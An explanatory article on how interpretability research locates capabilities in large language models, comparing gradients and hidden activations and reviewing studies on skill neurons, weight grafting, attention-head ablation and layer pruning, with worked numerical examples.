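# Where skills are stored in large language models: what middle-layer gradients and hidden activations show

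## Layers, activations, gradients and what it means to keep a skill

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts through many small corrections. Developers usually then change the model further, either by training it on a narrower body of text (fine-tuning) or by compressing it, which means removing weights or storing them at lower precision. Afterwards, the model keeps some of its skills and gets worse at others. For example, a model fine-tuned on legal documents may become worse at arithmetic.

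Researchers would like to predict which of a model's skills will last. A skill, or capability, is a kind of task the model can do, measured by its score on a test of that task. Researchers disagree about whether to look at a few layers of the network or all of them, and about whether to use hidden activations or gradients. Hidden activations are the vectors the network computes as it reads a text. Gradients describe how the loss on an example changes as the weights change. The claim that gradients from the middle layers capture retained capabilities better than activations do has at least three parts, each of which needs its own evidence: that the middle layers are the informative ones, that gradients are more informative than activations, and that the signal concerns skills that last.

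### One prompt, thirty-two layers

*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) uses prompts such as "Calculate: 652+185 = " with Llama-3-8B, a 32-layer model from Meta. These prompts are convenient because the model's vocabulary has a single entry for every whole number up to 1,000, so the answer, 837, takes one prediction instead of three.

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are the words, numbers and signs in its vocabulary, and looks up a vector for each. In Llama-3-8B, each vector is a list of 4,096 numbers. At this stage, the vector for "652" is the same whatever text surrounds it.

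The vectors then pass through the layers. A layer is one transformer block, and it has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: at the end of the prompt it can fetch something from the positions of "652" and "185", though no position can draw on text that comes after it. The feed-forward network then works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes a correction and adds it, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write (leaving out some rescaling steps) as

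$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{FFN}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention has made its addition. The vector $h_\ell$ that layer $\ell$ outputs for a token is the hidden activation, or hidden state, at that layer. Layers count from the input, so $h_0$ is the looked-up vector and $h_{32}$ is the last one, equal to $h_0$ plus 64 corrections. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. It has an awkward consequence for anyone who wants to locate a skill: whatever layer 10 writes may still be there at layer 25, unless some layer in between happens to cancel it.

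The model predicts the next token using only the vector at the last position. It multiplies that vector by a matrix to get one score $y_k$ for every token $k$ in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_k = e^{y_k} / \sum_j e^{y_j}$. If the model has worked correctly, most of the probability falls on "837".

This last step is linear apart from the rescaling, so we can split the score of "837" into a sum with one term for each component of each layer, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando et al., 2024) does. The terms show which layers raised the score, but they don't settle where the skill is, because what a late layer adds depends on what the earlier ones added.

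Studies often single out the middle layers, meaning those away from both ends of the network, but they define the range differently. In a 32-layer model, "middle layers" could mean layers 9 to 24 or only layers 14 to 18, so the layer numbers matter more than the label.

### From an error to a gradient

Training the model on this prompt requires the correct answer. The loss measures how badly the prediction missed that answer. It is usually $L = -\log p_t$, where $p_t$ is the probability the model gives to the target token $t$. If the model gives "837" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69; at 0.99 it is 0.01. The gradient is the set of rates at which the loss changes as each weight changes. Training moves the weights a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient. The layer-wise gradient is the part of the gradient for one layer's weights.

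Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, starts at the output and works down. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, set out the steps for language models. At the output, the error for each token is simply its probability, minus 1 if the token is the target. For any linear map $y = Wh$ inside the network, write $d$ for the error that arrives from above, that is $d_i = \partial L/\partial y_i$. Each output is $y_i = \sum_j W_{ij} h_j$, so the weight $W_{ij}$ affects only $y_i$, and does so at the rate $h_j$. Therefore $\partial L/\partial W_{ij} = d_i h_j$, or for the whole matrix

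$$\nabla_W L = d\,h^\top .$$

The gradient for $W$ is the outer product of the error $d$ and the activation $h$, so it contains every entry of $d$ multiplied by every entry of $h$. The error for the step that produced $h$ is $W^\top d$, and the same procedure repeats there.

A case with two dimensions makes this concrete. Suppose the vocabulary holds only "837" and "827", the last activation is $h = (2, 1)$, and

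$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad y = Wh = (2, 2).$$

Equal scores give each token a probability of 0.5. With "837" as the target, the error is $d = (-0.5,\ 0.5)$ and the gradient is

$$d\,h^\top = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -0.5 \\ 1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A step of size 0.1 against this gradient changes the rows of $W$ to $(1.1,\ 0.05)$ and $(-0.1,\ 1.95)$. The scores become 2.25 and 1.75, the probability of "837" rises to 0.62, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.47. The error passed to the layer below is $W^\top d = (-0.5,\ 1)$, computed with the old $W$.

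Now suppose the answer key misprints the answer as "827". The activation is still $(2, 1)$, because the model does the same computation on the same prompt. But the error becomes $(0.5,\ -0.5)$, and every entry of the gradient changes sign.

Anyone with a prompt can record its activations, but computing the usual training gradient also requires a target. The model's own answer can serve as the target, but that is still a choice. The activation $h$ depends only on the prompt and the layers below, while the gradient $d$ also depends on the layers above and the target. The gradient shrinks as the model gets better at an example. When the model gives "837" a probability of 0.99, the error is only $(-0.01,\ 0.01)$. A small gradient can therefore mean that the model already does well on the example, so by itself it is weak evidence about whether the layer matters.

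Comparing two examples brings out the same difference. If their gradients for a matrix are $d_1 h_1^\top$ and $d_2 h_2^\top$, the dot product of the gradients is

$$(d_1 \cdot d_2)\,(h_1 \cdot h_2),$$

the similarity of the errors times the similarity of the activations. With the right key and the misprinted one, the activations are identical and the gradients are exact opposites. Whether the extra factor is useful information about a skill or mostly noise is an empirical matter, and a good part of the dispute comes down to it.

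When a prompt has several tokens, each one contributes its own outer product, and the gradient of a matrix is their sum. Katz and colleagues use this to prove that the gradient's rank is at most the number of tokens. For a single token, the gradient of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, but two vectors of 4,096 numbers determine all of them. Because layers add to the residual stream, the error from the model's output also reaches every lower layer directly, where it combines with the error that passes back through the layers in between.

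Some studies keep only the size of the gradient. They measure a layer's sensitivity by its Fisher score, the average squared gradient of its weights. For the toy matrix and its one example, the score is $(1 + 0.25 + 1 + 0.25)/4 = 0.625$. Squaring removes the signs, so the misprinted key would give the same score.

### Scores before and after

Capability retention is the share of an earlier score that remains after further training or compression. If a model gets 80 of 100 arithmetic questions right before fine-tuning and 70 afterward, it has retained 70/80, or 87.5%, of its score.

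The ten-point drop could mean that the model lost ten correct answers and gained none, or that it lost 25 and gained 15. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore score each question separately. A question answered correctly both before and after post-training counts as retention, and one answered correctly only before counts as forgetting. A model that lost 25 of its 80 correct answers kept only 55, or about 69%. They also correct for guessing. If the test offers four options and the model guesses whenever it doesn't know, their formula attributes about two of those 25 losses to lucky guesses on the first test.

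Researchers measure forgetting as a drop in a model's score on an earlier task after further training, whether or not the knowledge is gone. They call a sharp drop catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual explanation, which is that updates for a new task disturb the representations that earlier tasks relied on. But a model may also fail to produce a fact it still holds. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes knowledge that training has erased from knowledge that it has only hidden. Either can lower accuracy, so a single accuracy figure isn't enough to distinguish them. If a different prompt or brief retraining restores the score, the knowledge was probably only hidden.

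### The working methods

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to fine-tune a model by training far fewer parameters. The original matrix $W$ stays fixed, and training adjusts two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it, so that $y = Wh + BAh$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, with $A$ and $B$ of rank 8, this trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. $B$ usually starts at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as before. Skills can still change during training even though $W$ is fixed, because the model computes with the sum $W + BA$. When a study that uses LoRA reports gradients, readers need to check whether they are gradients for $W$ or for the added matrices.

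A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from activations or gradients. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, a 2025 paper on three-digit sums, uses probes to predict the first digit of the model's answer from its hidden states for a prompt such as "652+185". A probe with enough capacity can learn almost anything, so careful researchers also train it on random labels and report how much better it does on the real ones.

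Ablation means switching off a component to see which scores fall. The simplest way to ablate a whole layer is to set both of its additions to zero, so that $h_\ell = h_{\ell-1}$ and the vector passes through unchanged. If the arithmetic score falls, that suggests the model needs the layer for arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the layer is sufficient. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) notes this limit for causal interventions of this kind.

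Data selection means choosing which examples to train on, often by their similarity to examples of a target task. To improve a model's arithmetic, for instance, one might search a large dataset for the examples most similar to a few worked sums, comparing their gradients, activations or text embeddings (vectors that a separate model assigns to whole passages). Gradient similarity also matters for forgetting, because a training step tends to raise the loss on an old task when its gradient opposes that task's gradient. Some gradient-based selection methods don't need a target task. One such method, from *Learn More, Forget Less* (2025), is meant to limit forgetting and selects examples by the size and statistical distribution of their gradients in a preliminary round of training.

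### Three meanings of "stored in a layer"

Someone who writes that a model stores arithmetic in a certain layer may mean that a probe can detect the skill there, that disabling the layer makes the skill fail, or that training the layer changes the skill.

Readability, ablation and training could each point to different layers. If layer 18 works out 837 and writes it into the residual stream, a probe could read the answer at all fifteen layers from 18 to 32, provided nothing erases it. Ablation would point to layer 18 and the layers that feed it, but disabling layer 25 might do no harm. Training could point to layer 5, among others, because changing that layer alone might alter what layer 18 receives and ruin the sum.

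Each test can also mislead. Barez and colleagues warn that a successful probe shows that information is present, not that the model uses it. Ablation can miss a layer whose work another layer duplicates, and it can wrongly implicate a layer that every skill depends on. If disabling layer 1 wrecks arithmetic along with French and spelling, few people would conclude that arithmetic is stored in layer 1. Training may change one layer so that it overrides what another layer does, while leaving that other layer unchanged. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction for facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They argue that where the network carries a piece of information is a different question from where one should intervene to change it.

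Four positions run through the research:

- A skill depends mainly on a small, identifiable part of the network (the claim of localisation).
- A skill is spread over much of the network's depth, and no handful of layers decides whether it survives.
- Gradients tell more about a skill than activations do, because they also register the answer and how the weights would have to change.
- Hidden activations are enough, and they are cheaper to collect.

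People who disagree about where a skill is stored often mean different things by "stored". If a model loses a skill when researchers disable three layers, that supports the claim that the skill is localised, in the sense that the model needs those layers. A probe could still read the same skill at twenty layers, which someone else could cite as evidence that the skill is spread out, and both would be right about what they measured. Activations bear most directly on what can be read at a layer, and gradients on what training would change in that layer.

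## The case that a skill depends on a small part of the network

If a skill depends on a few components, copying them from a model that has the skill into one that lacks it should transfer the skill, and removing them should damage that skill and little else. A skill spread evenly over the network would fail both tests, because no small set of components would be enough to transfer it or would matter much more than any other. The best evidence for localisation is that, since 2022, researchers have found small sets of components that pass one test or the other, such as a few thousand weights out of tens of millions, or five attention heads out of about a thousand.

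### Skill neurons

Researchers first looked for skills in single neurons. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues found neurons that tracked sentiment in a recurrent network, an older design of language model. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, looked for such neurons in RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer transformer trained to fill in missing words. A neuron here is one unit of a feed-forward network, which first turns its input vector into a longer list of numbers. Each number is the activation of one neuron.

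Wang and colleagues used prompt tuning, which trains a few extra vectors to place in front of every input and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. They then treated each neuron as a classifier that predicted one label if its activation at one of the extra vectors was above its average, and the other label if not. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, the best single neuron was right 91.6% of the time, compared with 91.8% for the whole prompt-tuned model. The method did worse on a three-way test of sentiment in tweets, where a classifier that used only the top neurons scored 56% and the full model scored 70%.

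This shows only that the answer can be read from those neurons. To test whether the model uses them, Wang and colleagues added random noise to the neurons' activations, and accuracy fell much faster than when they added noise to randomly chosen neurons. They also held 98% of the neurons in the top nine layers at their average values, so only the top 2% could respond to the input. Prompt tuning on this reduced model still reached 89.3% on SST-2, but on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 76.8% to 70.0%. No other study described here comes as close to passing both tests with the same components, although the researchers left the attention part of every layer intact.

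The neurons seem to predate the tuning. With random, untrained prompts, the best neuron still scored 78.1% on SST-2, compared with 52.8% in a network with random weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one model, used only English classification tasks and did not examine attention heads. They also found that the neurons were more task-specific in the higher layers, which doesn't support the idea that skills are stored in the middle of the network.

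### Copying a skill with a few thousand weights

Skill neurons don't tell us which weights hold a skill, since many weights contribute to each activation. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, looked for the skill in the weights themselves. Their method, grafting, has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the original model on a task, which changes its weights from $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ to $\theta_{\text{ft}}$.
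2. Search for a mask $\gamma$, a list with a 1 or a 0 for every weight, that has very few 1s and still gives a low loss on the task.
3. Build a new model that takes the fine-tuned value wherever the mask has a 1 and keeps the original value everywhere else:

$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \gamma \odot \theta_{\text{ft}} + (1-\gamma) \odot \theta_{\text{pre}}.$$

For example, if fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.20 to 0.26, the grafted model uses 0.26 if the mask has a 1 for that weight and 0.20 if it has a 0. The grafted model gets no further training.

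Gradient descent can't directly adjust a mask of ones and zeros, so in the second step Panigrahi and colleagues let each entry take values between 0 and 1. They started with the weights that fine-tuning had moved furthest and took 100 gradient steps, changing only the mask. When the mask is very small, the weights chosen this way do much better than the ones that moved furthest.

On 13 classification tasks with 4,096 training examples per class, masks covering at most 0.01% of RoBERTa-base's weights (fewer than 8,500) recovered over 95% of the fine-tuned model's score. Average accuracy fell from 92.0% to 91.3% on single-sentence tasks and from 84.3% to 80.9% on two-sentence tasks.

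The 95% figure somewhat overstates the graft's success, because it includes answers that a model would get right by guessing. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, a random mask of the same size scored 50.7%, the optimised mask 84.7% and full fine-tuning 88.0%. Measured from the random mask's score, the graft recovered about 91% of what fine-tuning had added, which is still a lot for 8,500 weights. GPT-2 small, which predicts the next word as current chatbots do, needed a mask five times as dense, and its MNLI score dropped from 72.3% to 67.6%.

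The grafts were also fairly specific to their tasks. When Panigrahi and colleagues trained one model on eight datasets at once, the masks for different tasks barely overlapped, and grafting one task's weights mostly helped that task and closely related ones.

Panigrahi and colleagues also ran a small test of forgetting. They trained a model on QNLI, then on news topics, then on film reviews. With ordinary fine-tuning, QNLI accuracy ended at 67.5%, down from 88.0% after training on QNLI alone. With grafting, it was 86.5%. But the grafting procedure restores the original weights before each evaluation and inserts only the changes for the task being tested and earlier ones. For QNLI, the first task, this removes everything the model learned later. The result shows that a few thousand weights can store a skill, but the paper leaves open whether grafting can produce a single model that keeps all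 three skills.

A more serious limit is that the experiments above used plain stochastic gradient descent. When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW, a widely used optimiser, they found no sparse graft that worked well. They did find such grafts when they added a penalty on how far the weights moved, or trained on several tasks together. Whether a new skill ends up in a few weights therefore depends partly on how it was trained, and a result for one optimiser may not hold for a model trained differently.

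*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) extends the idea to facts a model learns during fine-tuning. The method swaps whole components instead of single weights, and can swap different components at each token. For example, one can use the fine-tuned feed-forward networks in the upper half of the layers only at the last token, and check whether the model produces the new fact. The experiments cover versions of Llama 3, Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma.

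### Finding attention heads by removing them at random

Each layer's attention consists of several heads, which work in parallel and each add to the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in total. The obvious way to find the heads behind a skill is to switch off each one in turn, remove the one whose loss lowers the score most, and repeat. Finding five heads this way takes 5,120 evaluations of the model.

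Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, needed only 100 to 200 evaluations to find the attention heads for most skills. In each evaluation, they switched off a random 1% to 5% of the heads and scored the model on a small sample of the task. They balanced the random sets so that every head was switched off about equally often. In the search for maths heads in Llama 3.1 8B, they switched off about 20 heads in each of 100 runs, so each head was off in about two runs.

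They then assume that the losses add up. If $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 when run $i$ switches off head $j$ and 0 otherwise, the score in run $i$ is

$$y_i = \beta_0 + \sum_j \Phi_{ij}\,x_j + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\beta_0$ is the score of the intact model, $x_j$ is the change caused by losing head $j$, and $\varepsilon_i$ absorbs noise and any interaction between heads. With 1,024 unknowns and 100 equations, ordinary regression has no unique solution. Compressed sensing is a set of techniques for recovering a signal from few measurements when most of its entries are zero, and here it takes the form of a Lasso regression over the $M$ runs:

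$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; \frac{1}{2M}\,\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert_1 .$$

The last term penalises the total size of the effects, which pushes most of them to zero. The method selects the five heads with the most negative $\hat{x}_j$. The search is based on the assumption that few heads matter, so the evidence comes from the next step, in which Bair and colleagues switch off those five heads and run the full tests.

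They did this for six instruction-tuned models, three Llama and three Qwen 2.5, and for four capabilities: mathematical reasoning, writing code, swearing and rhyming. The table shows average scores, in per cent, on GSM8K (school maths word problems) and MBPP (short programming tasks), and the share of its original score that each model lost.

| Model | GSM8K, before → after | Share lost | MBPP, before → after | Share lost |
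|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.9 → 10.1 | 69% | 32.2 → 25.3 | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.7 → 24.8 | 62% | 46.2 → 35.8 | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.5 → 37.8 | 52% | 58.4 → 46.7 | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.5 → 31.9 | 50% | 53.6 → 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.6 → 22.1 | 73% | 37.6 → 2.7 | 93% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 45.8 → 22.5 | 51% | 36.0 → 0.0 | 100% |

Rhyming scores fell by 17 to 33 points and swearing by 22 to 80, with wide variation between runs. The average over four general tests of reading, common sense and knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. In Llama 3.1 8B, disabling the five selected heads lowered the GSM8K score by about 41 points, while disabling five random heads lowered it by about 6. That gap is hard to explain if the model spreads its maths evenly over its heads.

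Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to localise their skills more. I would expect that to be a fragile conclusion.

The GSM8K loss in the Llama models rises from 23 points in the smallest to 41 in the other two, but the smallest started at 32.9% and couldn't have lost 41 points. As a share of the original score, the loss shrinks with size, and the Qwen models show no steady trend in maths. A more telling difference is that removing a single head from either of the two smaller Llama models reduced scores on several multiple-choice knowledge tests to near chance while leaving other skills mostly intact. The 8B model had no such head. The small models may rely on a head that handles the question format rather than any one subject.

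The label "maths heads" also needs care. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the heads found with GSM8K cut scores on plain arithmetic by 60 points, as the label implies. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing the GSM8K heads barely affected arithmetic, which went from 51.7% to 49.7%. In the 8B model, two heads account for most of the drop. Earlier research found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Removing them may stop the model from retrieving the numbers, which would ruin its maths even if other parts of the network do the calculation.

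Bair and colleagues describe the task-specific heads as necessary but not sufficient, because the model performed poorly when they kept only those heads and removed most of the others. They also excluded what they call universal heads, which are mostly in the first two layers and whose removal damages many skills. Removing one of these from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its scores by 81 points in maths, 63 in code and 38 on the general tests. The search sometimes returned universal heads, so part of the specificity in the results comes from filtering them out.

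A drop in score after ablation is also only a net effect. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) looked for sets of up to three heads whose removal raises a score, and found one for each of the 12 combinations of model and task they report. The largest gain was in arithmetic, where SmolLM3, a 3B model, went from 70.4% to 83.5% on questions that the search hadn't used. They also prove that removing heads can improve performance in a much simplified attention model trained on two conflicting tasks. Training puts the conflicting feature into particular heads, and removing those heads helps one task and harms the other. This supports localisation in the sense that a few heads have large effects, but as Nguyen and colleagues note, ablation doesn't reveal what the removed heads compute.

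### Reading capabilities from single heads

Zhao, Liu and colleagues used probes instead of ablation in *Probing and Boosting Large Language Models Capabilities via Attention Heads* (EMNLP 2025). They defined five capabilities: mathematical reasoning, reading comprehension, commonsense reasoning, scientific reasoning and professional expertise. For each one, they collected questions with right and wrong answers and trained a separate probe on the output of every attention head to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. In models with 7B parameters or more, the probe on the best head for each capability was right over 70% of the time.

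Zhao and colleagues found that the heads that best predicted reading comprehension were concentrated in the middle layers of the Llama 3 models and the upper-middle layers of the Qwen2.5 models, with similar patterns across model sizes within each family. They show this on a map of all the heads but do not specify a range of layer numbers. They also listed the 16 best heads for each capability in Llama 3.1 8B, and more than half of the heads on these lists appeared on only one.

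They then used the heads to select training data, choosing the 5% of a training set whose activations at the relevant heads were most similar to those of a few examples of the target task. Llama 3.1 8B trained on this selection scored 65.9% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 70.2% on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. Training on data selected by LESS, which uses gradient similarity, gave 65.1% and 66.2%. In Llama 2 7B, using the final layer's hidden state instead of the selected heads lowered the MMLU score from 51.2% to 49.3%. So the choice of heads is informative, and activations did at least as well as gradients here.

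But this evidence shows where a capability can be read, not whether it depends on those heads, because Zhao and colleagues didn't remove the heads to see which scores fell. Each capability also had its own data, so some of the separation between heads may reflect differences between the datasets. They tested models only up to 8B parameters. They also assigned capabilities to the benchmark's subjects by hand, though having another language model assign them gave a similar, slightly smaller gain.

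### A few components can sit in many layers

The few heads or weights that a skill depends on can be spread across many layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the five heads that Bair and colleagues list for GSM8K are in layers 13 to 17 of 32, which fits the idea that the middle layers matter most. The five for code are in layers 2, 16, 25 and 32. In Qwen 2.5 7B, four of the five GSM8K heads are in the first two layers and the other is in layer 21. The weights in Panigrahi and colleagues' grafts were mostly towards the middle of RoBERTa's 12 layers, except in the graft for news topics.

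In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) scored every weight by its size times the strength of the activations it receives. They took the top-scoring weights for maths in each layer and discarded any that also ranked highly for general language tasks. Setting the remaining weights to zero destroyed performance on GSM8K in five models of 1B to 8B parameters, while reading comprehension and general knowledge fell about as much as when they zeroed the same number of random weights. In Llama 3.2 1B, the model in which they checked the location of the maths weights, those weights were spread roughly evenly over all the layers. The method itself produces some of that evenness, because it picks the same percentage of top weights within each layer. Still, the results show that a skill can depend on a specific subset of weights without depending on a specific layer.

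Removing or training whole layers tests the claim about layers more directly, and so does copying them. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, copied an unbroken span of layers from a model trained for reasoning into an ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same design. They chose the span by comparing activations in the reasoning model with those in its base model, and picking layers whose relation to the rest of the network had changed most. (They call their measure a gradient, a term from brain research, but it has nothing to do with the gradient of the loss.)

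The spans covered 15% to 35% of the layers. Across six sets of models, the grafts raised average accuracy on three maths tests by 3.2 to 5.1 points, though two models got slightly worse on one of the tests. The receiving models could still solve 91.9% of the problems they had solved before, compared with 82.2% for equally wide grafts that didn't overlap the chosen span. The graft's position therefore affects both what a model gains and what it retains, but a span this wide localises a skill much less precisely than five heads do.

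A small set of weights that carries a skill may be one of many such sets. Panigrahi and colleagues compared their optimised masks with masks made from the weights that had the largest squared gradients before fine-tuning. At 0.01% of the weights, the gradient-based masks scored 65.1% on QNLI, against 84.7% for the optimised ones. At 0.1%, they scored 81.3% against 86.0%. The two masks at that size had less than 5% of their combined weights in common, so two almost separate sets of weights could each carry most of the skill.

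Lee and colleagues found something similar with whole layers. Copying layers 14 to 19 of a medical model into its instruction-tuned parent raised the parent's score on medical exam questions from 63.2% to 69.6%, about two-thirds of the gap between the two models. Replacing those layers in the medical model with the parent's did not lower its score, which went from 73.0% to 73.8%.

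## The case that skills are spread across the depth of the network

Lee and colleagues could undo six layers of a medical model without lowering its exam score. Other researchers delete layers outright, a method called layer pruning. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed nearly half of the 80 layers of Llama-2-70B before its scores on two question-answering tests collapsed. The same kind of pruning hurt maths scores as soon as any layers were removed, so the question-answering results don't show that half the network is unimportant.

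The best argument that skills are spread across the network's depth is that removing different layers breaks different skills, and the layers that seem to matter change with how researchers test the skill. If that is right, a study that uses a single test will find the layers needed for that test, and no short list of layers holds a model's skills in general.

### Removing half the layers

If a block of $n$ layers adds very little to the residual stream, the vector that leaves the block, $h_{\ell+n}$, points in almost the same direction as the vector that entered it, $h_\ell$, and the model may not miss the block. Gromov and colleagues measured this with the angle between the two vectors at the last token of a text:

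$$d(h_\ell, h_{\ell+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h_\ell \cdot h_{\ell+n}}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert\,\lVert h_{\ell+n}\rVert}\right).$$

A distance of 0 means the same direction, and 0.5 means a right angle. The researchers averaged the distance over many texts, deleted the block with the smallest average and connected the layers on either side. The layer after the gap then received input unlike what it had received in training, so they usually "healed" the model with a short round of LoRA training on ordinary web text.

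The smallest distances were mostly between deep layers, though the last layer changed its input a lot. A simpler rule, deleting layers backwards from the second-to-last and then healing, worked nearly as well. Deleting 40 of 80 layers this way removes layers 40 to 79, including much of what other studies call the middle.

On MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, scores stayed roughly flat as more layers were removed, then dropped abruptly to the 25% expected from guessing. The drop came after 45% to 55% of the layers were removed in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in the Qwen models. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage, followed a similar pattern.

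After healing, the loss on web text rose slowly and steadily as more layers were pruned, with no jump at the point where MMLU scores collapsed. Unlike MMLU scores, scores on GSM8K (school maths problems) and HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a description) fell with any amount of pruning. Gromov and colleagues conclude that the shallow layers probably store knowledge, while the deeper ones matter for higher-level computation such as mathematics.

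The experiment doesn't fully support the first half of that conclusion. A flat MMLU score shows that the remaining layers are enough to pick the right answer, but the deleted layers may have held some of the same knowledge.

### What retraining did not bring back

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in LLMs*, deleted one layer at a time from instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Some deletions were nearly harmless, such as those of early layers in Qwen and some deep layers in Llama. Others sharply lowered scores on GSM8K or on HumanEval+, a test of writing short programs, and the critical layers differed between models and between the two tests. Summaries of news articles suffered less, except when a deletion left the model unable to write coherent text.

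Slight damage anywhere in the network could look like a loss of reasoning because of how reasoning is tested. A multiple-choice test usually compares the probabilities of a few given answers, while a maths problem requires a long chain of correct steps. A model that gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time completes the chain only 37% of the time.

Shrestha and colleagues tested this with questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", checking only the first token of the answer. Over 200 such questions, Llama's accuracy still fell substantially when they deleted layers near the middle of the network. The deletions therefore damaged arithmetic itself, as well as the multi-step reasoning that depends on it. This is fairly direct evidence that the middle layers matter for one skill in one model, though it comes from ablation rather than gradients. In Qwen, the frequent arithmetic mistakes appeared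 when they deleted deeper layers. Deleting Qwen's layer 23 also sharply increased the number of unmatched brackets in its code.

They then removed a quarter of the layers and tried to repair the models. They had each intact model answer the prompts in a public dataset and fine-tuned its pruned version on those answers, which in most cases worked better than fine-tuning on the dataset's own answers. The table shows how much of its original score Llama 3.1 8B kept after this retraining, for two ways of choosing which layers to remove. One removes the layers with the lowest "Block Influence", meaning those that change their input least, and the other removes the deepest layers.

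| Test | Lowest-influence layers removed | Deepest layers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Seven classification tests (average) | 90.3% | 89.5% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 75.8% | 62.8% |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 63.4% | 55.6% |
| MBPP+ (code) | 39.0% | 25.1% |
| XSUM (summaries) | 75.4% | 2.9% |

The two models have nearly the same classification average, but the first does better on all the other tests. Summaries account for about two-thirds of the gap between their averages on the four writing tasks, so whether pruning spares summarisation, as is commonly claimed, depends on which layers are removed.

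Retraining did not fully restore arithmetic either. Pruning had cut average accuracy on the short arithmetic questions to 34.3% across the three models. Even in Llama, where the remaining gap was relatively small, accuracy after retraining was about 50%, compared with 60% before pruning. The retrained models also still wrote code with unmatched brackets and undefined variables. Shrestha and colleagues call the damage irreversible, which seems too strong. They mostly retrained with a form of LoRA on modest amounts of data, and they note that other researchers have recovered more by training on billions of tokens.

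Scores fell gradually as more layers were removed. With two layers removed, Llama and Qwen kept 85% to 90% of their scores on the four writing tasks after retraining. With about 10% of the layers removed, the better pruning methods kept nearly 80%, and with about 15% removed, they kept around 70%. One would expect this gradual decline if many layers each contribute a little, although an average over four tasks can hide a sudden failure in one of them.

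### The same questions, scored three ways

If the choice of test affects which layers look important, the effect should appear even when the questions stay the same. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) deleted single layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the models on MMLU in three ways: by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, by scoring each answer as a continuation of the question, and by letting the model write until it reached an answer.

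Under the first two methods, only deleting the earliest layers hurt scores much. When the models had to write out answers, deleting middle and deep layers also caused large drops. The questions and the deleted layers were the same, so the scoring method alone changed where the skill appeared to be. A researcher who used only the first method could reasonably have concluded that MMLU knowledge is stored in the first few layers.

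The results also depended on the task. In Llama 3.1 8B, deleting an early layer lowered the HellaSwag score by up to 30 points, while deleting a middle or later layer made almost no difference. On MathQA, a multiple-choice maths test, deleting a layer lowered the score by at most 6 points by the same measure, but the losses extended to the middle layers. Looking up a value in a list of key-value pairs depended almost entirely on the first few layers, where deleting one could lower the score by 80 points.

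The HellaSwag result appears to contradict Gromov and colleagues, who found that any pruning hurt HellaSwag performance, even though they removed mostly deep layers. The two studies used different models, and Song and colleagues removed one layer at a time while Gromov and colleagues removed blocks of layers. Neighbouring layers may compensate for one missing layer but not for several. In that case, single deletions would understate how much a skill depends on the deeper layers as a group.

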